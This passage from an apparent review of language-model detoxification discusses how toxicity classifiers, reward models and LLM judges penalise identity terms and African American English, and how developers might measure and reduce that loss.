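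A scorer that relies less on individual words can flag harmless swearing less often and also catch more abuse that contains few swearwords. Zhou and colleagues also tested their classifiers on 3,000 sentences, including 300 toxic ones with hardly any swearwords, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". All of the classifiers did badly, but those trained with learned-mixin did better than the uncorrected one.

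### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

Recent work on reward models has focused on other spurious features, such as the length and formatting of a reply. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one quality improves or worsens. The reward model learns from pairs of original and rewritten answers as well as from ordinary preference data.

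They also take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the reward model should score them equally. With Δ for the difference in reward and σ for the function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn it into a probability, the loss for such a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which irrelevant features differ between the answers.

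A reward model trained this way from Gemma 2 chose the better reply in 87.8% of RewardBench comparisons, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. On the safety questions, the figures were 87.1% and 77.5%. It was also more robust to 21 of 23 kinds of change that do not alter the meaning, such as paraphrases and added code. The main experiments did not cover identity terms or dialect.

The ties might help with identity terms. If one answer politely mentions Muslims and the other names no group, scoring them equally discourages a penalty on the word. But if the first answer insults Muslims, the same tie trains the reward model not to penalize the insult, even though the insult is objectionable whatever the question was. The higher accuracy on safety questions suggests that this did little general harm, but that figure doesn't measure insults separately.

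*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds a fairness constraint for demographic groups to the training of the reward model. In one test, on the demographic bias benchmark HolisticBias, the reward model chose the least toxic of ten replies to each prompt. The chosen replies were less toxic than replies taken directly from the language model. However, this kind of selection is also an effective way to remove harmless mentions of a group. To show that the constraint prevents this, the researchers would need to count how many chosen replies still discuss the group.

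The effect of a remedy also depends on which rewards it makes equal. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave the same reply a higher reward when the prompt indicated a white person or a man. A difference shared by all replies to a prompt cancels out in training, so removing it would improve the audit figures without changing the assistant. The paper also reports that the reward model prefers replies tailored to the prompt. This preference does affect training, because reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for answering demographic groups differently.

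### Written criteria in place of a score

A developer can also give a language model written criteria and have it judge each text. Under these criteria, a text might count as toxic if it insults or threatens someone, but naming a group would not count as an insult. The developer can then correct a known mistake by rewriting a sentence instead of relabeling thousands of tweets. The model's judgments can be used to filter training data or as a reward.

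The judge may not follow the criteria reliably. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested a comparable instruction, which told language models to be fair when giving economic advice in India, such as salary estimates. The instruction reduced demographic bias in many models but increased it in others. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it increased bias in only one model, GLM 5.1. These results are a reason to test each judge separately instead of relying on its instructions, though they don't show how often a judge would wrongly call a text toxic.

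Dialect bias may be harder to correct than identity-term bias. Hofmann and colleagues found covert prejudice in language models, so a judge could follow a rule about naming groups and still rate AAE more harshly. In the annotation experiment by Sap and colleagues, people given information about dialect also changed only some of their answers.

The harm from the judge's errors depends on which texts it wrongly flags. Suppose that 4% of a model's continuations are harmless mentions of a group, and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of those mentions. With a reward of 1 for unflagged text and 0 for flagged text, a β of 0.1 would remove the flagged mentions almost completely, but the overall share of mentions would fall only to 3.8%. If the flagged mentions were a random selection, readers would hardly notice the loss. With the same 5% error rate, if the flagged mentions were all the ones written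 in AAE, the model would stop writing about the group in that dialect.

### Reporting results by group

Developers can report other measures alongside toxicity, whatever produces the reward. Welbl and colleagues recommend reporting loss gaps for different topics and dialects, and using separate test sets for different kinds of toxicity. They consider a model's ability to handle text about different groups, and text in those groups' dialects, necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

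A small loss gap can hide strong suppression, so the report should also include how often the model harmlessly mentions each group in response to neutral prompts. Human ratings by group and dialect would show whether the remaining text is fluent and relevant.

Such ratings need several raters for each text. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also found that scoring only the first 20 tokens can cause errors, because the cut may leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end. For the human ratings, they used longer texts and removed unfinished sentences. Human and automatic scores tended to agree more on longer texts.

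Reporting how much harmless text about minorities each model has lost lets a developer choose between models, though it does not change them. If people judge two versions equally toxic, the developer can release the one that has lost less of this text.

### What a model should be able to write

Researchers disagree about which losses from detoxification matter. Xu and colleagues count it as a harm when a model becomes worse at AAE. Welbl and colleagues think a language model generally should not write reclaimed slurs, so by their standard a remedy that restored those slurs would be a mistake.

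AAE speakers do not always want a chatbot to write AAE. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used three language models to rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 dialogues, from settings such as healthcare, education and customer service, in AAE at low, medium and high strength. The raters were twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and often used it. They rated a chatbot writing mainstream English best on every characteristic, and its lead was especially large on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE increased.

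Poor imitation may explain much of this. The high-strength versions respelled words to imitate pronunciation more than three times per turn on average, and Finch and colleagues suspect that these respellings made the text seem exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to write like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most sounded like a young man. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

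The study also does not show how AAE speakers want a chatbot to answer when they write in AAE. Only the chatbot's lines had been rewritten, and the students judged conversations written by a language model instead of having their own. In a second test with eight raters, spoken chatbots with an African American voice did better than one with a mainstream voice, and the best combination was an African American voice reading mainstream English.

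Comments from AAE speakers in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) also varied. One participant thought a chatbot writing AAE sounded like a prank, while another felt closer to it. Mire and colleagues argue that AAE speakers should have a say in how systems use their dialect and warn that companies could appropriate it without understanding its cultural significance.

These positions conflict less if we distinguish between understanding AAE, writing in AAE, and writing about Black people. A student may prefer replies in mainstream English and still expect the chatbot to understand a question in AAE. Someone may dislike a chatbot that uses reclaimed slurs but want it to recognise that a greeting containing one is friendly. A model can also write about Black or gay people in mainstream English, so objections to imitating a group's speech don't justify avoiding the group as a subject.

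Mire and colleagues point out that even improving models' understanding of AAE could do harm, by making surveillance of its speakers easier. But this is an objection to particular uses, and a model that misinterprets AAE also serves its speakers badly when they ask it for help.

Understanding AAE and writing it need separate tests. Perplexity on AAE tweets measures how likely a model is to write such tweets, so a model that understands AAE but always answers in mainstream English could score badly. Researchers can test understanding by asking the same questions in both dialects and comparing the answers. The sharper loss of topicality after AAE prompts in the study by Xu and colleagues is therefore better evidence of a failure to understand than the rise in perplexity.

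The choice of detoxification method also affects which abilities a model retains. A developer who wants an assistant to understand AAE but answer in mainstream English can keep AAE in the training data and apply the reward only to the replies. Filtering AAE out of the training data would deprive the model of the text from which it learns to understand AAE.
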